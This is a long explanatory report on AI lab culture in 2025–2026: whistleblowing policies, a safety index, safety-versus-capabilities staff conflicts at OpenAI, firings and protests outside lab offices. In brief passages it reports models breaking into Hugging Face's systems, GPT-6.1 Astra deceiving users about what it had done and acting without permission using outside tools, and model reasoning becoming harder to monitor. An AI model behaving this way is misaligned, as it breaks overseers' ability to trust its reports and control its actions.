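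A policy also can't help staff who don't know about it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, says it has evidence that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. It has an interest in this finding because it campaigns for companies to publish these policies, but employees who need help also have a reason to contact it.

The law had begun to offer more protection by 2026. California's SB 53 protects staff who report violations of its safety rules or disclose specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. An engineer who found that their employer had hidden a dangerous test result would have a fairly clear case for protection, but someone like Coxon, who thinks the company's whole strategy is reckless, would find it harder to point to a violation or a specific danger. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which could reveal some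 problems without an employee having to risk their job.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

The institute's July 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare the companies. Institute staff collected evidence on nine of them up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades, and no company scored above a C+ overall.

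One of the six areas, governance and accountability, covers whistleblowing and how companies treat dissent. The table shows the grades for eight of the companies, with examples from the evidence the reviewers received.

| Company | Governance grade | Examples from the record on dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements; no known retaliation since mid-2025 |
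| OpenAI | C | Dispute over exit terms in 2024; dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
| Google DeepMind | C− | An engineer says Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against military work, which Google disputes |
| Meta | D+ | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
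| xAI | F | Anonymous staff leaked a project that asked employees to record their faces to train its Grok model |
| DeepSeek | F | No public record of incidents |
| Z.ai | F | No public record of incidents |

Allegations like these don't establish what happened. The index also lists a whistleblowing claim by a Google sales employee that a British judge later dismissed. Apart from the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, the cases in the table weren't about existential risk. They show how a company responds when staff embarrass it, not how often researchers worry, though that response could affect whether a worried researcher speaks up.

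The institute acknowledges that it can't check what companies say about themselves, and that its focus on documents may miss factors such as safety culture. Its standard of good practice does include one measure of that culture, a published anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it gave the reviewers includes no such survey from any of the nine companies.

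The institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Fortune (2025) noted that it had enlisted figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that call and whether it answered the institute's survey.

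Both indicators belong to the information-sharing area, so they don't directly affect the governance grades. But two of the seven reviewers have also campaigned on these questions. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement and co-wrote Field's interview study, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. The factual entries in the index, such as whether a company has published a policy, are more useful to a sceptical reader than the grades.

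Those entries also show that leaders differ in how openly they discuss danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly talk about extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of Google, for whom DeepMind's researchers also work, do not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the biggest risk "could be missing out".

The reviewers thought Meta had started to engage with extreme risks after a change of leadership. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, despite Elon Musk's long record of warnings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta was the only American company that ignored the institute's survey in 2025, and that it answered in 2026 but xAI did not.

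### Chinese companies

There is much less evidence on Chinese labs, and nearly all of it concerns leaders rather than staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and the company's leaders don't discuss extreme risks. Their silence may be weak evidence of what they believe, because the Chinese government reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

At a state-backed conference in 2025, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli raised a serious concern about AI, though not about extinction. He said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, which he expected AI to shake "to its core" by freeing people from work.

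Leaders at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, have gone further. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, has acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss the subject in public.

Chinese companies' low grades are hard to interpret. The institute warned in 2025 that it was scoring them on norms such as self-governance and publishing information, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese developers must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before releasing a model, so they may see less need for voluntary promises. But when the institute compiled its 2026 index, no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the most extreme risks.

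Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the 2026 survey. The institute found no public reports of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at Z.ai or DeepSeek. Some of its reviewers said this left little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any mistreatment. The lack of reports could mean that staff had nothing to complain about or that they were afraid to complain.

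## How safety staff and capabilities staff regard one another

OpenAI staff have fought over safety more publicly than those at any other frontier lab, so most of what outsiders know about relations between safety and capabilities staff comes from there. The two groups have disagreed about how careful to be, but the worst fights were largely about power or whether to trust Sam Altman.

### The early factions and the 2020 split

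In OpenAI's early years, Altman described its staff as three rival groups, which he called exploratory research, safety and startup. The exploratory researchers wanted to make models more capable, the safety group wanted to prevent catastrophe, and the startup group wanted to turn research into products quickly. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarised Karen Hao's book about the company, calls these factions "irreconcilable". That is probably too strong, since some of OpenAI's best-known researchers moved from one kind of work to another.

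Altman's description is more useful than the usual account of two camps because it separates people who want to build stronger models from people who want to sell them. A researcher who cared only about ambitious experiments could be just as annoyed as a safety researcher when the company used its chips for a product launch.

The first big split came in 2020, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the quarrel behind it in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes their account at length in *OpenAI #16*.

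While OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to keep the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help that rival instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

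Months later, according to the notes, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

The clause mattered for safety because it was OpenAI's promise not to race to the end. But the people who left weren't opposed to powerful models. Amodei had led the research behind GPT-3, then the company's most capable model, and Anthropic soon trained large models of its own. He had stopped trusting Altman to keep promises, and wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so the notes are better evidence of how he felt than of what Altman did.

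### The board crisis of 2023

By 2023 there was friction at OpenAI over the pace of releases. The Atlantic reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, grew more concerned about the nonprofit's mission as Altman and Greg Brockman pushed to commercialise OpenAI's work. The release of GPT-4 frustrated the alignment team, which included a growing number of people who feared existential risk. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as its co-author Hao discussed with Tech Policy Press.

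OpenAI's board had its own reasons to worry. An employee asked one director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about a breach in India, where Microsoft had let people use an early ChatGPT model before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

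That autumn, Sutskever sent board members about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run the company. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's description of Sutskever's and Amodei's documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever concluded that this behaviour didn't create the right environment for building safe artificial general intelligence. He saw safety and trust as the same issue, because a board can't supervise a dangerous technology if the chief executive misleads it.

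The board fired Altman in November. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who left with him, and about nine in ten staff signed a letter demanding his return. He was back within five days, and Sutskever, McCauley and Helen Toner lost their board seats, as *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* recounts.

The letter did not divide capabilities staff from safety staff. Jan Leike, who led alignment research, publicly called on the board to resign, and Sutskever himself signed the letter. The board had said little in public beyond accusing Altman of not being consistently candid, so most employees were judging a dismissal that nobody had properly explained.

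They also had a lot to lose. Fortune (2023) wrote that each employee would have to decide whether they supported "a lot of people getting rich", a phrase of Altman's, or OpenAI's original mission. But an employee who cared only about the mission could also have signed, believing that the mission would suffer more if hundreds of colleagues moved to Microsoft. The letter shows that staff wanted the company to survive with Altman in charge, but it provides little evidence of how they viewed safety research.

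### The computing power promised to Superalignment

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike and given it four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The announcement said that failure could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

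Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

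The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. If its total later grew tenfold, the company could have kept its promise by giving the team 2% of the new total. But the team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its computing power that much in that time. Murati's reported answer also makes little sense if the team was getting what OpenAI had promised.

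Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He accused the company of putting products ahead of safety culture and processes (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor".

Part of this was an ordinary fight over resources. Chips are scarce at every lab, and a capabilities researcher whose experiment lost its place in the queue might have complained just as bitterly. But how a company allocates its chips is also good evidence of its priorities, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time.

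OpenAI then split the team up among other teams. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote about this in *Openness on OpenAI*. He admired both leaders and was shocked that Leike had gone, but he decided to spend his remaining months at the company doing what he could for safety. He hoped to get watermarking, which marks text as AI-generated, into use after a long delay.

The break-up looked bad to some outside observers. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI: Exodus* that no other departures would have lowered his confidence in OpenAI as much as those of Sutskever and Leike. Others were less sure it was a loss, as the title of a newsletter by Holmes, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggests. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate department that hears about decisions afterwards. But they may also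 find it harder to object, because they report to managers who have a launch date to meet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more say over what was appropriate to publish. He did not direct this complaint at the people who train models.

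Fortune (2024) described a clash between earlier employees, who came from AI research and safety, and hundreds of newcomers from product, sales and marketing. That division puts many capabilities researchers on the same side as the safety staff.

### What each side says about the other

Safety staff mostly complain that other priorities win when they conflict with safety. Leike said products took priority. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He didn't blame products or any particular group, and neither man accused capabilities researchers of bad faith.

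When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that the world urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, a capabilities researcher who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied bluntly that researchers would first need the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He thought Leike's urgency came from a distorted view of reality, and he wasn't surprised that colleagues had wanted to sideline the Superalignment group. In his view, safety researchers were working on a problem that nobody could yet define, at the expense of work with visible results.

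LeCun's timing now looks poor, given what models could do two years later, but part of his objection still holds. Research on systems that don't exist yet can go badly wrong because nobody can test it on those systems. Leike's side could answer that waiting for the systems to exist is dangerous if people can't correct the first serious failure.

OpenAI's leaders have tended to reject the division between safety and capabilities. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that the line was much fuzzier than people think, since methods that sound like alignment research also make models more useful. Brockman and Altman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" a year later, in their reply to Leike's resignation.

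The argument that safety work also makes better products is right about some kinds of work. A coding agent that lies about whether it ran the tests, for example, is a bad product as well as a badly aligned one. But the argument works less well for research with no immediate commercial use, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching. It also doesn't help with decisions about speed. Another month of testing may improve a product, but the company may still lose customers if a rival launches first.

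Capabilities staff below executive level have said much less in public about their safety colleagues. The few who have are fairly friendly. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, thought OpenAI did more safety work than its critics realised. The few industry respondents in Field's survey were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. An engineer who thought it was would have little reason to say so under their own name, especially at a company whose leaders often speak about danger, so public statements probably understate any contempt.

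### Safety staff's power over decisions

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Ftrain. It didn't do technical research on controlling models. Many people took its closure as another retreat from safety, partly because of the team's name, but it is much weaker evidence that safety staff lost influence than the end of the Superalignment team was.

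That same week, news broke that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". In March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reported that age checks had unacceptable error rates, and that advisers had warned the feature could become a "suicide coach". Investors also had doubts, so we can't tell how much the staff's objections mattered.

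Safety staff gained more formal power after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means a model must pass alignment tests before even the company's own staff can use it.

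*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its immediate predecessor, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

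Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to shelve the company's newest model. She said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the best evidence that safety staff can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a finished product while it was competing hard with Anthropic. But both faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an agent that lies about its work or does things they haven't asked for, so the decision doesn't show what would happen if a model was dangerous but commercially excellent. OpenAI also kept building stronger models. It said it would work on the safety of future ones, which it expected to be even more capable.

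Within days of that decision, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. ABC News reported both men's statements in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

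OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) covers the dispute for NPR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also defended itself in an internal memo. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the researchers broke a rule, or whether anyone had enforced it before.

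In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that until the previous week, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team, but worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, because nobody now knew what conduct was still acceptable.

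The letter partly contradicts Kokotajlo's account of a chilling effect in 2024, and is hard to reconcile with David Robinson's description of the culture as broken, which he published the same week. The three researchers had a reason to praise the old norms, since they were arguing that their own conduct had been normal. But staff may well have been free to object while lacking the time or power to change a launch, and Robinson's complaint was closer to that lack of time or power. The News International reported that OpenAI responded to him by saying it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The cancelled release is better evidence of this than the company's statement.

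OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The Decoder said the dismissals followed an internal power struggle and called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever. Even if every allegation in both cases was true, safety researchers at OpenAI could reasonably conclude that working with outsiders is risky. This matters more for them than for most staff, because outside evaluators are among the few people who can check their work.

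### Worry outside the safety teams

Alarm also comes from outside the safety teams, so staff do not divide into two clear camps. The leaders of pretraining at Anthropic and several of OpenAI's pretraining staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at both companies before he quit. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, works on neither safety nor capabilities research. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios.

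Some examples are weaker than they look. In February, Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* listed the post among warnings about rising dangers. KFGO, which didn't name the engineer, said the same post alluded to widespread job loss, so Pham may have meant a threat to people's livelihoods rather than to their lives. Axios added that most people at the companies were still optimistic about steering the technology without great harm to society.

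Staff outside the safety teams also object to things unrelated to extinction. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned "on principle" over its agreement with the Pentagon (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

Safety researchers don't all think alike either. Evan Hubinger has publicly warned about extinction but considers most current models fairly well aligned. The eight DeepMind alignment researchers who rated Yudkowsky's arguments rejected some of his gloomiest conclusions. Safety researchers, who work on the problem every day, may be more worried about it than their colleagues and also more hopeful that someone can solve it.

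Some people have also worked on both capabilities and safety. Sutskever became known for making neural networks more capable, then co-led the team that was supposed to control them. John Schulman helped invent the reinforcement learning methods behind ChatGPT, took charge of alignment work at OpenAI, and left for Anthropic in August 2024. Wang, one of the three fired safety researchers, coined the term "pacing", which the July statement later used. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that statement, including many who work on making models more capable.

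Safety staff are still more likely than capabilities staff to leave in protest. Seven of the nine people in the earlier table of public resignations worked on safety, governance or readiness for advanced AI, although such staff are a small part of either company. Journalists may be quicker to notice when a safety researcher quits, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Safety staff also have more reason to leave if they feel ignored. A pretraining engineer who loses an argument about safety can still train the model, but safety work is pointless unless somebody acts on it.

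### Whether the employer matters more than the job

Anthropic's staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July statement on its first day, and visitors to the two companies have described very different levels of worry. The gap between companies looks larger than the gap between jobs, but a difference between safety and capabilities staff could by itself produce a difference between companies if one employs a larger share of safety staff.

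The mix of jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI probably accounts for some of the gap between their first-day signing rates. Suppose that at both labs, 40% of safety staff and 2% of everyone else would sign. If safety staff made up 20% of Anthropic's workforce and 3% of OpenAI's, 9.6% of Anthropic's employees and about 3.1% of OpenAI's would sign, almost exactly the first-day rates. But Anthropic would need about 1,100 safety staff for this to explain the whole gap, which seems too many.

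The best comparison would be between people with the same job at different companies. Coxon, who did the same work at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes much better. He is one person and spent only four months at Anthropic, but the mix of jobs at each company can't easily explain his impression. Capabilities researchers at Meta heard the chief AI scientist dismiss existential risk for years, while those at Anthropic worked for founders who had left their previous employer partly over safety. This difference probably affected whom the companies attracted or what people felt able to say.

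More worry doesn't always make a company more cautious, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI announced it was pausing some work because of safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried about AI in general but more confident in their own precautions. OpenAI had also just had a serious incident, which would have made it hard to continue unchanged.

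### Do safety teams make the labs look better than they are?

Some critics think the main effect of a safety team is to make its employer respectable. They argue that a famous alignment group lets worried graduates join a lab with a clear conscience, and that politicians may leave that lab alone. The quotation that best supports them comes from Leike, who told The New Yorker that the announcement of the Superalignment team "was a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz goes further and says the promise of resources for the team was fake from the beginning. He argues that people relied on the promise, and that OpenAI has since tried to make everyone forget it.

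Leike's remark also shows that OpenAI needed such a tool. Leaders wouldn't promise a billion dollars' worth of computing power to keep researchers who didn't care about safety. Similarly, executives had earlier discussed getting countries to compete to fund OpenAI, but abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan. If Hedley is right, idealistic employees had power over the company, but only while they were hard to replace and willing to leave.

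Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared OpenAI's dissenters in 2024 with earlier "conscientious objectors" at Google and Meta, and noted that most employees seemed content. If the comparison holds, a company can employ people with strong principles, lose some of them every year and carry on much as before.

Safety staff answer that their work is useful even if it also helps the company's image. Aaronson stayed to get a specific safeguard into use. Korbak investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a problem for anyone trying to catch a model that misbehaves. He and his two colleagues wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". A lab that fired all its safety staff would still build the models, but fewer people there would know what was wrong with them.

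This reply is strongest when the work changes a decision, as the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra did. It is weaker when a team finds a problem and the launch goes ahead anyway, since the company can then tell the public that experts examined the model. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened. The three fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors inside the company, which would give the public a way to find out.

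## How staff respond to protest at their offices

Since September 2025, protesters have fasted, marched and blocked doors outside the offices of the frontier labs. A few employees came out to talk to them, and many more walked past in silence. No lab employee is known to have publicly credited a protest with changing their mind or making them quit. Several executives have moved towards the protesters' main demand, but probably not because of the protests.

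Most reports of sympathy among staff come from protest organisers, who are more likely to remember the people who stopped than those who hurried by. Journalists have seen much less sympathy.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. It lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that he called on the company's "management, directors, and employees" to stop endangering the public. He told another striker the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." On the first day of the strike, he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. Almost two weeks later, Anthropic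 hadn't responded publicly.

Michaël Trazzi, who had worked on AI safety research, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, joined him two days later. Trazzi fainted and stopped after about a week on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet carried on.

Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He chose this demand because he thought Hassabis might agree to it within weeks.

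*Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) gives the best independent account of how DeepMind's staff behaved. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices had stopped to chat, but many more kept their eyes on the floor as they passed. During the interview, a part-time researcher came out to ask about the protest and said he thought the discussion was important and was curious about people's opinions. Waite doesn't name him or report what he thought of the protesters' demand, so his visit doesn't show that he agreed with it.

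Trazzi described a warmer response. He wrote during the strike that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had supported him, and that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. When he released a documentary about the protest, he said it had also received internal support from DeepMind employees. His claims may be true, and they fit what Waite saw. But "support" could mean anything from offering him a kind word to arguing his case in a meeting, and his claims don't show how many employees did either.

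Trazzi may have got a better reception because he made a limited request, whereas Reichstadter accused Anthropic's employees of recklessness. But Trazzi could also talk to researchers as a former colleague in their field, and the offices were in different countries. With one strike at each company, we can't tell which difference mattered, or whether Anthropic's staff really were less friendly.

### "Quit your job!"

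On 3 March 2026, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters after the company replaced Anthropic as the US military's main AI supplier. They chanted "Quit your job!" and wrote it in chalk on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a handful of people, presumably OpenAI employees, going in and out and "studiously avoiding eye contact". OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

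Most of the protesters the reporter interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. Their worries included surveillance, data centres and billionaires. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped start the 2023 extinction statement, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody", but he was speaking at a protest about a military contract. An employee who avoided the crowd might have agreed with him about extinction but not about the contract, or the reverse.

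At least one employee resigned that month, as the protesters' chant had urged staff to do. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, left because she objected to the Pentagon agreement. There is no evidence that the protest influenced her.

Executives may worry more about their staff's opinions than about protesters outside their offices. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because "they cared about placating employees", while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He was accusing a competitor, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. Still, the memo suggests he thought employees could affect how a lab handled a military deal.

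### The marches for a conditional pause

Trazzi later organised a group called Stop the AI Race. It asks the chief executive of every major lab to commit to a conditional pause, as he had asked Hassabis to do. The table lists its main marches in San Francisco in 2026 and other protests outside the labs that year.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | OpenAI | About three dozen |
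| Saturday 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Between a few dozen and 200 |
| Saturday 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Low hundreds |
| Thursday 17 September | OpenAI and Anthropic, then City Hall (planned route) | About two dozen |
| Tuesday 20 October | OpenAI | About two dozen |
| Thursday 19 November | Anthropic | About 100 or more |

Counts of the March crowd vary most. Futurism reported nearly 200 people, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens outside Anthropic, where the march began. The protesters had a lot in common with the people they were trying to reach. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as mostly male and very earnest, with esoteric signs. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "consistently candid", a joke about the OpenAI board's explanation for firing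 Sam Altman in 2023.

The July march was larger and more varied. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) follows it from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The writer Robin Sloan joined because the demand was specific and the companies could conceivably meet it. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he describes a "goofy and polite" event with a marching band. He doesn't mention any lab employees in the crowd, but he could easily have missed any who didn't want attention.

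The organisers wanted employees to attend. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal posted before the march, urged people to come even if they worked at one of the companies. It also addressed worries that might keep them away, some of which the author shared.

One worry was that being photographed at a protest could get an employee in trouble with human resources. The author acknowledged some risk but pointed to California laws that protect employees' political activity. The author also suggested that staff agree to go only if their colleagues did, because if ten people from one company came, the story would be about the group rather than any one of them. For employees who feared looking like hypocrites, the author argued that only an insider could tell the public, "I'm building them; and I'm still asking you to slow down". Those who feared seeming to protest against their own company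 could say they supported a goal that it had already suggested it shared.

The author also warned that some people would probably shout "Quit Your Job", but thought employees should come anyway because the crowd would otherwise hear only the harsher voices. That is a lot to ask of someone who is still deciding whether their job is wrong. A broad coalition brings more people, but an employee who joins it is also more likely to stand beside someone who despises them.

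The timing of a protest may affect how staff react as much as its tone does. The marches of 21 March and 11 July both took place on Saturdays, when many staff were presumably at home. Most of the weekday protests, which employees could easily have seen, drew two or three dozen people. We can therefore infer little from a lack of visible staff reaction at the bigger marches.

Employees who stay away from a march may still be concerned. *Pacing the Frontier* came out 17 days after the march, with several times as many signers as the march had participants. Signing took a few minutes and didn't criticise anyone's employer, whereas marching took up a Saturday and might have meant being photographed outside one's own office. The march may have encouraged a few people to sign, but there is no good evidence that it did.

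By the September march, the protesters could cite two of the chief executives in their support. Two days before the march, Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Amodei had just endorsed slowing the race. Trazzi wrote that Amodei and Altman were both advocating government intervention but that the federal government hadn't answered, so he asked AI company employees to join the march and call on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause in the city. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that the rally drew about two dozen people. It was held on a Thursday morning at short notice, so the low turnout doesn't show that employees rejected the idea.

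The October rally was part of a wider campaign. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, organised walkouts in 50 American cities. Protesters outside OpenAI called for an AI freeze and displayed signs about water and unelected technology companies.

### Arrests and another hunger strike

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, making many people in San Francisco rich on paper. That day, protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to remind people that it had warned of catastrophe as it prepared to go public. *'We don't want to die'* (AFP, 2026) reports around a hundred protesters, and *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports more than a hundred. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors,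 and then formed a wall in front of the entrance.

Blocking a door, unlike holding a sign, forces staff to encounter protesters. It also puts police between the two sides, which makes the kind of conversation Waite saw in London less likely.

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI, put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, and add a message titled "AI might kill everyone" to all its products.

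A second person joined the hunger strike on its second day, and several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that the strike reached its tenth day on 2 December. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Davis's request for comment.

Callender's demand about self-improvement has a basis in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The company disclosed there that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement, which many of its employees worry about. But employees can't meet the other demands themselves, and a company that had just sold shares to the public was unlikely to give up most of its revenue.

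### What executives have said about a conditional pause

Four months after the London strike, Hassabis came close to granting Trazzi's request. At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate for a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter.

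Stop the AI Race linked the answer to the London protest, pointing out that this had been the protest's main demand. But Hassabis said he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that it was "always my dream" for researchers to collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence approached. The strike may have made a journalist more likely to ask the question, but it is less likely to have changed his answer.

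According to the same group, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. Later in 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company, wrote in a passage that Sloan quotes that if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other frontier developers verifiably slowed down or paused too, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Sloan thought this was in the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something isn't the same as committing to do it.

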